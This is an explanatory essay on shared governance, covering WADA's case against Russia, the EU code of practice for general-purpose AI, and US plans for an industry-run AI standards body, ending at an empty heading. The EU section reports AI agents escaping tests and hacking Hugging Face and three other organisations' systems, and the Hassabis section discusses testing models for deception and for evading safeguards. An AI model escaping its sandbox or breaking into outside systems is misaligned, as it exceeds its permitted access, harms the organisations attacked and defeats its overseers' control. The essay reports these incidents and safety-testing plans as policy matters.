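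Public rules can be slow too. After complaints from companies and from governments inside and outside the union, the EU postponed its 2023 deforestation law twice, the second time until 30 December 2026 for larger companies. In the meantime, EU law required imported wood to be legally harvested, and only voluntary labels set a higher standard for forest management.

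## The World Anti-Doping Agency, governed half by states

Governments and the Olympic movement have jointly run the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) since 1999. It writes the rules on banned drugs for most international sport and checks that sports bodies and national testing agencies follow them. The founders of the forestry label, by contrast, left governments out, and governments later passed import laws of their own. WADA offers the strongest case for enforcement under shared control, because it won a penalty against Russia for doping that the Russian state had organised. ICANN declined to act against Russia, and the Kimberley Process could not even agree to discuss it.

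WADA grew out of a scandal at the 1998 Tour de France, when French customs officers found a large stock of drugs in a team car and police raided riders' hotels. Sports federations had their own lists of banned drugs and their own penalties, and they had little reason to look for scandals in events they sold to broadcasters. Governments had police and laws but no say in who could compete. When the International Olympic Committee (IOC) called a conference in Lausanne in early 1999, ministers refused to let the IOC run the new agency alone.

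### Half the seats and half the money

WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, based in Montreal, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020). Governments and the Olympic movement (the IOC, national Olympic committees and sports federations) hold equal numbers of seats on its board of about 40. Governments divide their seats by continent and usually send ministers or senior officials. A smaller executive committee with the same balance takes most decisions between board meetings. The Olympic movement also matches what governments pay toward the budget.

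The board can amend the World Anti-Doping Code, the main rulebook, by a two-thirds majority after consulting athletes, governments and the code's signatories. Neither half of the board can reach two-thirds without support from the other, but no single government can block a change. The executive committee updates the technical standards and the yearly list of banned substances. A substance qualifies for the list if it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can harm health, or its use violates "the spirit of sport".

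Athletes bear the heaviest duties under the Code but hold only a few seats. Some hold seats on the Olympic side, and reforms in 2022 added seats for WADA's own athlete council. Husein Alireza, a Saudi rower, won a second term on the board in November 2026 on the recommendation of the chair of the IOC's Athletes' Commission, according to Arab News' *Saudi Olympian Alireza reappointed to WADA Foundation Board*. His country's sports minister is also on the board. Athletes chosen this way may speak freely, but they owe their seats partly to the IOC, which WADA is supposed to watch.

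### How one code binds swimmers and states

A teenager who wants to swim for Spain needs a licence from the Spanish swimming federation. That federation belongs to World Aquatics, which has signed the World Anti-Doping Code and requires its members to apply it, so the licence commits the swimmer to rules she may never have read. She must accept tests at any time and is responsible for any banned substance in her body, whether or not she meant to take it. Intentional doping normally brings a four-year ban. If she reaches the elite, she must specify an hour each day and a place where testers can find her. International disputes go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne instead of the Spanish courts.

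Athletes do not really choose these terms. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater whose federation banned her in 2009 over abnormal blood values, argued that she had accepted arbitration only because she could not otherwise compete. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2018 that she had no real choice, but held that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) was independent enough to hear her case and faulted it only for refusing a public hearing. A rule-making body may therefore make consent a condition of taking part, at least in Europe, if the tribunal that hears disputes is fair.

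States do not normally bind themselves to a private foundation's rules, so governments made their commitments through a treaty. In 2005 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a convention against doping, which more than 190 states have joined. They commit to the Code's principles, restricting the supply of banned drugs, supporting tests and the equal split of WADA's budget. The list of banned substances is a binding annex, but the Code is attached for information only. States choose how to meet their commitments, and the convention provides no penalties for those that do little.

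The two routes meet in the national testing agencies. Many are public bodies or publicly funded, but they sign the Code in their own name, as Russia's agency, RUSADA, did in 2008. WADA has no authority over the Russian state, but it did have a contract with an agency that the state could influence.

### Entry to the Games

WADA runs no competitions. Inside World Football's *WADA delays decision on barring officials over unpaid dues* (2026) likens it to a global regulator, in contrast to FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, which control their own tournaments. The IOC and the federations control entry to major competitions, and WADA can use that control as leverage only because they have promised to carry out its decisions.

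That promise used to be less binding. In July 2016 WADA recommended that the IOC consider barring the whole Russian team from the Rio Olympics. The IOC left the choice to each sport's federation, and more than 270 Russians competed. The International Paralympic Committee had the same evidence and barred all Russian athletes from the Rio Paralympics. WADA then adopted a standard, in force from April 2018, that set penalties in advance for signatories that break the rules, sent disputes to CAS and required other signatories to apply the final decision.

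WADA's sanctions have worked quickly against smaller countries. In October 2021 WADA, a private foundation, declared the testing agencies of Thailand, Indonesia and North Korea non-compliant. Indonesia won badminton's Thomas Cup that month and could not raise its flag at the ceremony. Thailand was non-compliant because of its legislation, and the threat of losing its flag at sporting events led the government to amend the law within months. WADA cleared both Thailand and Indonesia in February 2022.

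### Russia's laboratory

In December 2014 a German television documentary alleged organised doping in Russian athletics. WADA's investigators confirmed widespread cheating, and in November 2015 the board declared RUSADA non-compliant. Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow testing laboratory, then told American journalists that the state had run the scheme, and WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate.

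McLaren reported in July 2016 that the laboratory first screened each sample. If one looked positive, a go-between obtained the athlete's identity from RUSADA and passed it to a deputy sports minister, who ordered the laboratory either to "save" the athlete or to "quarantine" the sample. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, those running the scheme swapped tainted urine for clean. McLaren concluded that the Ministry of Sport had directed the manipulation with active help from the FSB, Russia's security service.

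WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that Russia hand over the laboratory's data. Investigators already had a copy of the database from a whistleblower. When they compared it with the official version they collected in January 2019, they found deleted results and altered files. The manipulation included messages forged to incriminate Rodchenkov, according to Brooklyn Law School's *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes*.

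In December 2019 WADA's executive committee unanimously backed four years of penalties, but none took effect because RUSADA disputed them. WADA then referred the case to CAS in January 2020 and named RUSADA as the respondent, according to its legal note (WADA 2021). Ariste, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, instead describes this step as a Russian appeal, which obscures the fact that WADA had to prove its case, on the balance of probabilities, before it could punish anyone.

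### Two years instead of four

On 17 December 2020, three CAS arbitrators found RUSADA non-compliant and upheld the penalty rules, although RUSADA had signed an earlier version of the Code that did not contain them. They also held that RUSADA could not avoid responsibility by blaming the public authorities. They reasoned that WADA can act on governments only through its signatories, so it may hold a signatory responsible for data that someone else corrupted. This was harsh on RUSADA, whose director had publicly criticised the manipulation and lost his job in 2020, but otherwise any state could have cheated through a ministry that had not signed the Code.

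The panel nevertheless halved the period to two years. According to Firstpost, it cited proportionality and the hope of changing Russia's sporting culture for younger athletes. WADA had wanted Russians to compete only if they could show that the scandal did not implicate them. The Court of Arbitration for Sport instead let any Russian who was not serving a ban enter the Olympics and world championships, without the flag or anthem and in a uniform marked "neutral athlete". The word "Russia" could stay on the uniform if the neutral label was equally prominent, according to DW's *Russia Olympic ban upheld, but reduced to 2 years* (2020). RUSADA's fine was 10% of its 2019 income or $100,000, whichever was lower, according to Doping.nl's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*.

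The order also had gaps. Russia could not bid for world championships, but it could keep those it already had if moving them was "legally or practically" impossible, a loophole that Play the Game (2020) criticised. The order did not cover football's European championship, and Sport Resolutions reported that UEFA had confirmed Russia could still play in it. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, Russian athletes competed under the initials of their Olympic committee, won 71 medals and came fifth in the medal table.

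Critics called this a token punishment, and for most Russian athletes it was. Some leniency was defensible, since a 20-year-old swimmer in Tokyo had been about 13 during the Sochi Games. The pandemic had also delayed Tokyo by a year, so the shorter period still covered a summer and a winter Olympics. For a government that had spent heavily on sporting prestige, losing its flag and anthem at both was a real penalty, though a small one for corrupting an Olympics. It also came six years after the documentary. Russia's authorities denied manipulating the data.

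A private body can punish a great power, then, if it has good evidence, a contract with someone inside the country and a tribunal that the other members respect, but it cannot choose how severe the punishment will be. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the IOC recommended that federations exclude Russian athletes altogether, and most soon did. This went much further than anything WADA had obtained, and the owners of the competitions could do it when they wanted to, without a case before CAS.

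### The 23 Chinese swimmers

WADA's handling of a Chinese case did more damage to its reputation. Around New Year 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a domestic meet. China's anti-doping agency decided that their food had been contaminated in a hotel kitchen, where investigators reported traces of the drug. It neither suspended the swimmers nor announced the results. WADA could have appealed to CAS, but it consulted scientists and outside lawyers, concluded that it could not disprove the explanation, and did not appeal. Several of the swimmers later won medals in Tokyo. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, from the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

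WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud, to review the case. He found no sign that WADA had favoured China and judged its decision not to appeal reasonable. But he also found that the Chinese agency had departed from the rules, and thought it odd that WADA had not objected. His findings are better evidence against the charge of corruption than against the charge of weakness. WADA had chosen Cottier and set his questions. Because these concerned bias and the decision not to appeal, the review could not settle whether the swimmers had doped.

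Steptoe, an American law firm, accuses WADA of concealing the case even from its own executive committee. WADA replied that it had no ground to publicise a case in which the national agency had found no violation. That may be a fair reading of the rules, but athletes who had lost to these swimmers could not challenge a decision they did not know about. WADA relied largely on a file assembled by the national agency, which nobody tested in a hearing, whereas Russia's data had been checked against a rival copy and examined in a hearing before arbitrators.

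### The American dues

The United States was already unhappy with WADA over Russia. In 2020 Congress had passed the Rodchenkov Act, which lets American prosecutors pursue doping conspiracies at international events abroad. After the swimmers' case became public, federal investigators opened an inquiry. The IOC responded when it awarded Salt Lake City the 2034 Winter Olympics in July 2024, adding a clause that lets it cancel the contract if the United States undermines WADA's authority.

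The United States then stopped paying its dues. Front Office Sports' *Government Didn't Pay 2024 Dues to World Anti-Doping Agency* notes that the American contribution was the largest of any country but only a small part of the budget. The Biden administration withheld the 2024 payment, and the Trump administration withheld the next two. WADA put the debt at $11,425,221 in November 2026, according to A Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The Olympic movement matches only what governments pay, so if the United States withheld another $4 million and the match disappeared with it, WADA would lose about $8 million, or 14% of its 2027 budget.

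A U.S. law of February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but blocks its release until outside experts have audited the agency, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*. WADA replied that PwC already audits its finances every year and that the agency has had a risk and audit committee since 2022, as eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* reports. This only partly meets the demand, because financial audits do not examine how WADA judges doping cases. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, told reporters that "the contribution is not conditional" (WTOP News, 2026). The White House drug office said it would not be "bullied or manipulated" into paying.

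WADA's main penalty for non-payment is to take away the debtor's seats. Its statutes bar officials from a country in arrears from sitting on the board or the executive committee, according to a WADA statement quoted by The Sports Examiner. American athletes can still compete, as Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, stressed in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*. The chokepoint therefore protects the Code but not the agency's income. A proposal to bar officials of non-paying governments from major events would have changed that, at least on paper. The American member led its defeat in 2024, but the proposal came back after the United States had lost its seat. In March 2026 the executive committee put off a decision, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *WADA delays decision over potential ban of Trump from major sporting events*, and WADA said that the rule would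 not affect the World Cup or the Olympics in Los Angeles and Utah.

Washington has already lost influence by losing its seats. The Associated Press' *US drug czar blasts WADA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WADA did not invite American officials to a meeting about taking test planning at major events away from the host country's agency. The executive committee unanimously approved the change for the Olympics that September, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026), so Tygart's agency will not choose which athletes to test in Los Angeles in 2028. The rule is sensible, and Sochi is the best argument for it, but the decision was unanimous partly because the rule's strongest opponent had no vote.

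Withholding dues also happens outside shared bodies. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes similar pressure on international agencies that check for weapons. Countries other than the United States also owe dues. Russia says that sanctions have obstructed its payments, and an analysis reported by Fortune (2026) found that only 49% of African countries had paid for 2025. Governments are also slow to implement the rules. In December 2026, Bańka told Euronews (*WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect*, 2026) that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for the revised Code, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

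### Which conditions depend on sport

The penalty against Russia worked because the Olympics have no good substitute. Russia planned a rival event, the World Friendship Games, for 2024 and then postponed it indefinitely. The American professional football, basketball and baseball leagues have never signed the Code because they don't depend on the Olympics. They own their competitions, and their stars earn fortunes without the Olympics. They negotiate their own drug rules with players' unions.

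Excluding a country from sport also does little harm to other countries. No economy depends on Russian sprinters, and an athlete who would have finished fourth behind one wins a medal if the Russian is excluded. Few industries reward competitors so directly for enforcing a rule. Diamond buyers who shut out Russia, for example, lose their largest supplier.

The evidence depended less on features particular to sport. Laboratories can store urine samples and retest them for up to ten years, and few regulators can re-examine the conduct they police in a similar way. But the decisive proof in 2019 came from comparing two copies of a database, which any inspector with an independent copy of the records could do. WADA had its copy only because an insider had taken the risk of supplying it.

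WADA's legal design would be easier to copy. It set the penalties before the dispute, held signatories responsible for results regardless of fault, and left the verdict to arbitrators, so Russia had no veto at any stage. None of this is specific to sport, but signatories accepted these terms because refusing meant giving up the Olympics. An industry without an equally valuable prize would need another reason for its members to sign.

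## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

AI developers do not risk exclusion from anything like the Olympics, but a law backs the European Union's code of practice. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers any firm that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks.

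Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which in practice means the most advanced models.

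A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks does not specify which tests engineers should run. EU product law usually leaves such details to standards bodies, but they work slowly. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that Article 56 of the Act provides for a code to spell out the duties. The EU AI Office (2024), the Commission department in charge, told firms that they could rely on the code to demonstrate compliance or use "alternative adequate means". The law binds firms whichever they choose. A formal European standard would later give them a legal presumption of compliance, which is stronger than what the code offers.

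### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, to chair four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three covered how firms should identify systemic risks, reduce them by technical means and manage them internally. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other businesses, universities and campaign groups attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

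The chairs wrote each draft and the participants commented on it. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to respond. They made 354 written submissions through the Commission's platform. The second draft followed in December. The chairs conceded in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the short interval had limited them mainly to clarifications and added detail. The third draft came out in March 2025. The final text was due in May but appeared on 10 July.

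At working group meetings, participants could speak, question the chairs and answer polls, but there were so many of them that few could say much. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified this on the grounds that the Act makes providers the code's main addressees. It promised to share the workshop minutes with everyone. After the third draft, the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations and firms that build on other companies' models.

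### What happened to the risk of discrimination

The code's most important safety provision is its list of systemic risks, because firms must assess every risk on it. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. The third draft moved discrimination to a second list of risks, including privacy, that firms could choose to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group that took part in the process, objected to this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

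The dispute was over how to read the Act's definition of systemic risk, a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Even a simple program can reject job applicants because of their race, so on a narrow reading discrimination is not specific to advanced models. CDT replied that the Act's explanatory text mentions harmful bias and harm to privacy. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that an international scientific report counted biased outputs among the "already well established" harms of general-purpose AI. The definition gives the narrow reading some support, but that reading is hard to reconcile with an explanatory text that names bias as an example.

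Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act also protested. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, urging her to reject, "if necessary", any code that failed to protect society from risks to fundamental rights and democracy. According to Fortune (2025), they feared the Commission was giving in to lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

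The final text partly reversed this change. Signatories that provide systemic-risk models must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this compulsory list, but firms must now consider threats to fundamental rights when they search for further risks, and they decide whether any of those threats is systemic. The Commission described the law more firmly when enforcement began in August 2026, naming threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

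The chairs removed the risk from the compulsory list after firms attacked the second draft, and partly restored it after campaigners and legislators attacked the third. This timing is the main evidence about who persuaded the chairs. It suggests that each side could influence the text, although firms kept more of what they had gained.

A second provision was weakened less. The first draft proposed that independent experts assess systemic risks, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. The final code still requires outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already on the market or the firm has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The firm chooses the evaluator, much as logging companies choose their forestry auditors.

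### Privileged access and overreach

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, published the most detailed complaint in April 2025. Drawing on interviews and lobby papers, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules, according to Euronews (2025). The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two monitoring groups had also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, alleging that consultancies helping the Commission with the code had conflicts of interest.

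The Commission's defence of the workshops is reasonable, since rules about testing models need input from the people who test them, and published minutes reduce the risk of private deals. But it does not address a later allegation. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he probably knew how it worked, but he and Amin Oueslati were arguing for a strict code and did not say what their evidence was.

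Firms complained that the code went beyond the law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta, in a confidential lobby paper, called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened innovation. The American mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. When the final text came out, Virkkunen said that stakeholders had designed the code together and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. This reassured companies but did little to satisfy critics who thought the code suited companies too well. Nemitz and Oueslati replied to the firms more directly, recalling that Google had once claimed it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

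### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. That day Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 firms that had signed all three chapters, and did not explain the fall. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs, but no large Chinese developer.

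Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to the transparency and copyright chapters as harmful to innovation, according to Outlook Business (2025), and must show in another way that it meets the duties they cover.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Parts of the code are more specific than the law, as intended, and a firm may reasonably doubt whether regulators will treat that detail as optional. But Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the chairs finished the text, that it would not sign, so its objection was at least partly to the Commission's approach as a whole.

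### The price of refusing

A firm can legally refuse to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must then report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to test its models. Meta, which refused to sign, may thus still have to compare its practices with the code, which gives the code some force over firms that never signed it.

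Signatories get lighter treatment. The Commission said it would focus on whether they followed the code and would treat those who could not implement everything at once as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected them to face smaller fines. Signatories can withdraw at any time. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that refusing to sign also carried a legal risk in American courts, where a judge might treat ignoring the code as negligence after an accident. No court has ruled on this.

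It is less clear that signing changes what firms do. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the openness of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories scored better overall, but almost entirely because they published more about permitted uses, which companies that sell access to their models need to do anyway. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. Some of the models may be older than the code, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of signing, but it provides no evidence that the transparency chapter has made firms more open about how they build models.

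Under the Act, the Commission can give a code "general validity", which would extend it to firms that have not signed, but it has not used this power. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it not to underplay the power. They argued that some officials had instead treated large companies' signatures as the measure of success, so companies could extract changes by threatening not to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

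The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order corrections, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers.

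The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitored use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

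The harder cases came from accidents in testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic then reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The AI Office judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report of 14 October.

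According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the firms had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the whole code, yet they have faced the closest public scrutiny so far.

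Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks arising from their development as well as their use. But no court has ruled on how that duty fits with the exemption, so OpenAI or Anthropic could contest any penalty on this point.

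The AI Office also lacks staff. It had about 125 in October 2026, after adding 38 that summer, and Benifei called the number nowhere near enough. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers complained that the strictest duties still depend on what firms declare about themselves. They asked the EU to check claims about computing power and test results directly. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft Commission rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

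### Does the code share rule-making?

The drafting was consultation under Raymond and DeNardis's test. The AI Office chose the chairs, the chairs decided what to write, and the Commission and the member states decided whether the result was good enough. None of the thousand participants had a vote. Juha Heikkilä, a Commission adviser, praised the process for its "strong multi-stakeholder support" in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but no group could block a text the way registries can at ICANN or companies can in the Forest Stewardship Council.

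Model providers came closer to sharing power, because a voluntary code would have been nearly useless if the main developers had refused it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act itself gives them a leading role and everyone else a supporting one. They have kept that role since. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, and the Commission will send them any revised text to consider and sign. Any rule-making power the Commission shares therefore goes to a few firms, while civil society groups and smaller businesses give advice through a separate Advisory Forum.

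The Act binds developers without a contract or certificate. This makes the code much sturdier than the voluntary commitments that American developers have made at home, because a signatory that withdraws still has to meet the same legal duties.

A fined company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, lower or raise the fine. Businesses that build on a model can lodge a complaint against its provider under Article 89, and the AI Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and the public. People whose arguments were rejected during the drafting of the code have no comparable remedy. They can complain to the Ombudsman, whose findings do not bind the Commission, and campaign groups rarely have the right to challenge an EU decision in court.

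Governments therefore keep the power to approve, enforce and replace the rules, while companies keep their models and choose how to run them. This is partial state custody under the earlier definition, because the Commission can order a model off the European market.

### Developers outside Europe

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The chokepoint is access to about 450 million consumers, which gives the EU leverage over American companies that sell subscriptions and cloud services in Europe. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the firms that the AI Office will monitor. The EU has much less leverage over a developer with no European customers or offices, particularly one that publishes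 its model's weights for anyone to download.

Firms can also avoid European rules by keeping a product out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model does not protect Europeans from an attack launched with it elsewhere.

American politics limits the Commission more than the text of the law does. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Washington can also control whether European officials see a model at all. American export controls delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

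## American plans for an industry-run AI standards body

Congress has passed nothing like the AI Act, and the best-known American proposals of 2026 were modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, the firms that trade shares and bonds for the public. Brokers fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, describes the SEC as essentially delegating oversight to FINRA. The arrangement suited AI executives who expected some regulation and wanted to help write it.

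### How FINRA regulates brokers

Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938, and brokers founded FINRA's predecessor the next year. Firms could stay out, but the law let members refuse outsiders the wholesale discounts they gave one another, so outsiders lost business. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every broker that deals with the public. More than 3,000 firms now belong, and a firm that FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public.

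Brokers influence FINRA's rules, but FINRA cannot make major changes to them without the SEC's approval. If it wants brokers to keep records of customers' complaints for longer, for example, it files a draft with the SEC, which publishes the text, takes comments and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also rewrite or delete an existing FINRA rule.

FINRA's examiners can demand a member's documents and question its staff, and FINRA can expel a member that refuses. In June 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including about $12.6 million in compensation, partly for misleading customers and for system failures that locked them out of their accounts as markets fell in March 2020. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

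Firms do not control the board either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that public governors must outnumber industry governors, although critics worry that public governors can develop conflicts of interest. Supervision has still sometimes failed. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, owned a member firm and had held senior posts in the industry's own regulatory bodies. FINRA and its predecessor examined his firm repeatedly without finding the fraud. The SEC also missed it despite detailed warnings, so the failure was not limited to private regulators.

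### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis proposed a body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, which he now chairs. The US government would set up the body, and industry would provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive computers and well-paid researchers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

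The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored above a threshold on them would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the threshold, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. Frontier Labs would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days" before release. Testers, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Hassabis expected the body to write its tests with the labs at first, and later to write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

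Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) treated these two powers as the core of the plan.

The text's "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model three days before release would still comply. A review before release also would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month, because they did so during an internal test. Hassabis wanted the body to encourage strong internal security and vetting of important staff as best practices, but not to enforce them.

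Rival executives Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal, according to Claims Journal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems. All three also wanted the United States to set the terms. They had a practical reason to prefer a standing body, because the US government had already intervened that summer in the release of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and both companies thought it had gone too far.

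### The Treasury plan

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Wall Street firms that were worried about AI-assisted hacking would have joined AI companies in setting the standards. Bloomberg said it was unclear which tests the body would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC's role would be.

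The SEC was an odd choice, since it exists to protect investors and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. Fortune (2026) was not quite right to explain the choice by saying that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders, and since 2020 the Federal Trade Commission has supervised a private authority for horse racing. Congress passed a law for each industry, and the SEC's authority over FINRA does not let it regulate AI models.

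The White House drafted an executive order, but the order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

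### A standards body without the government

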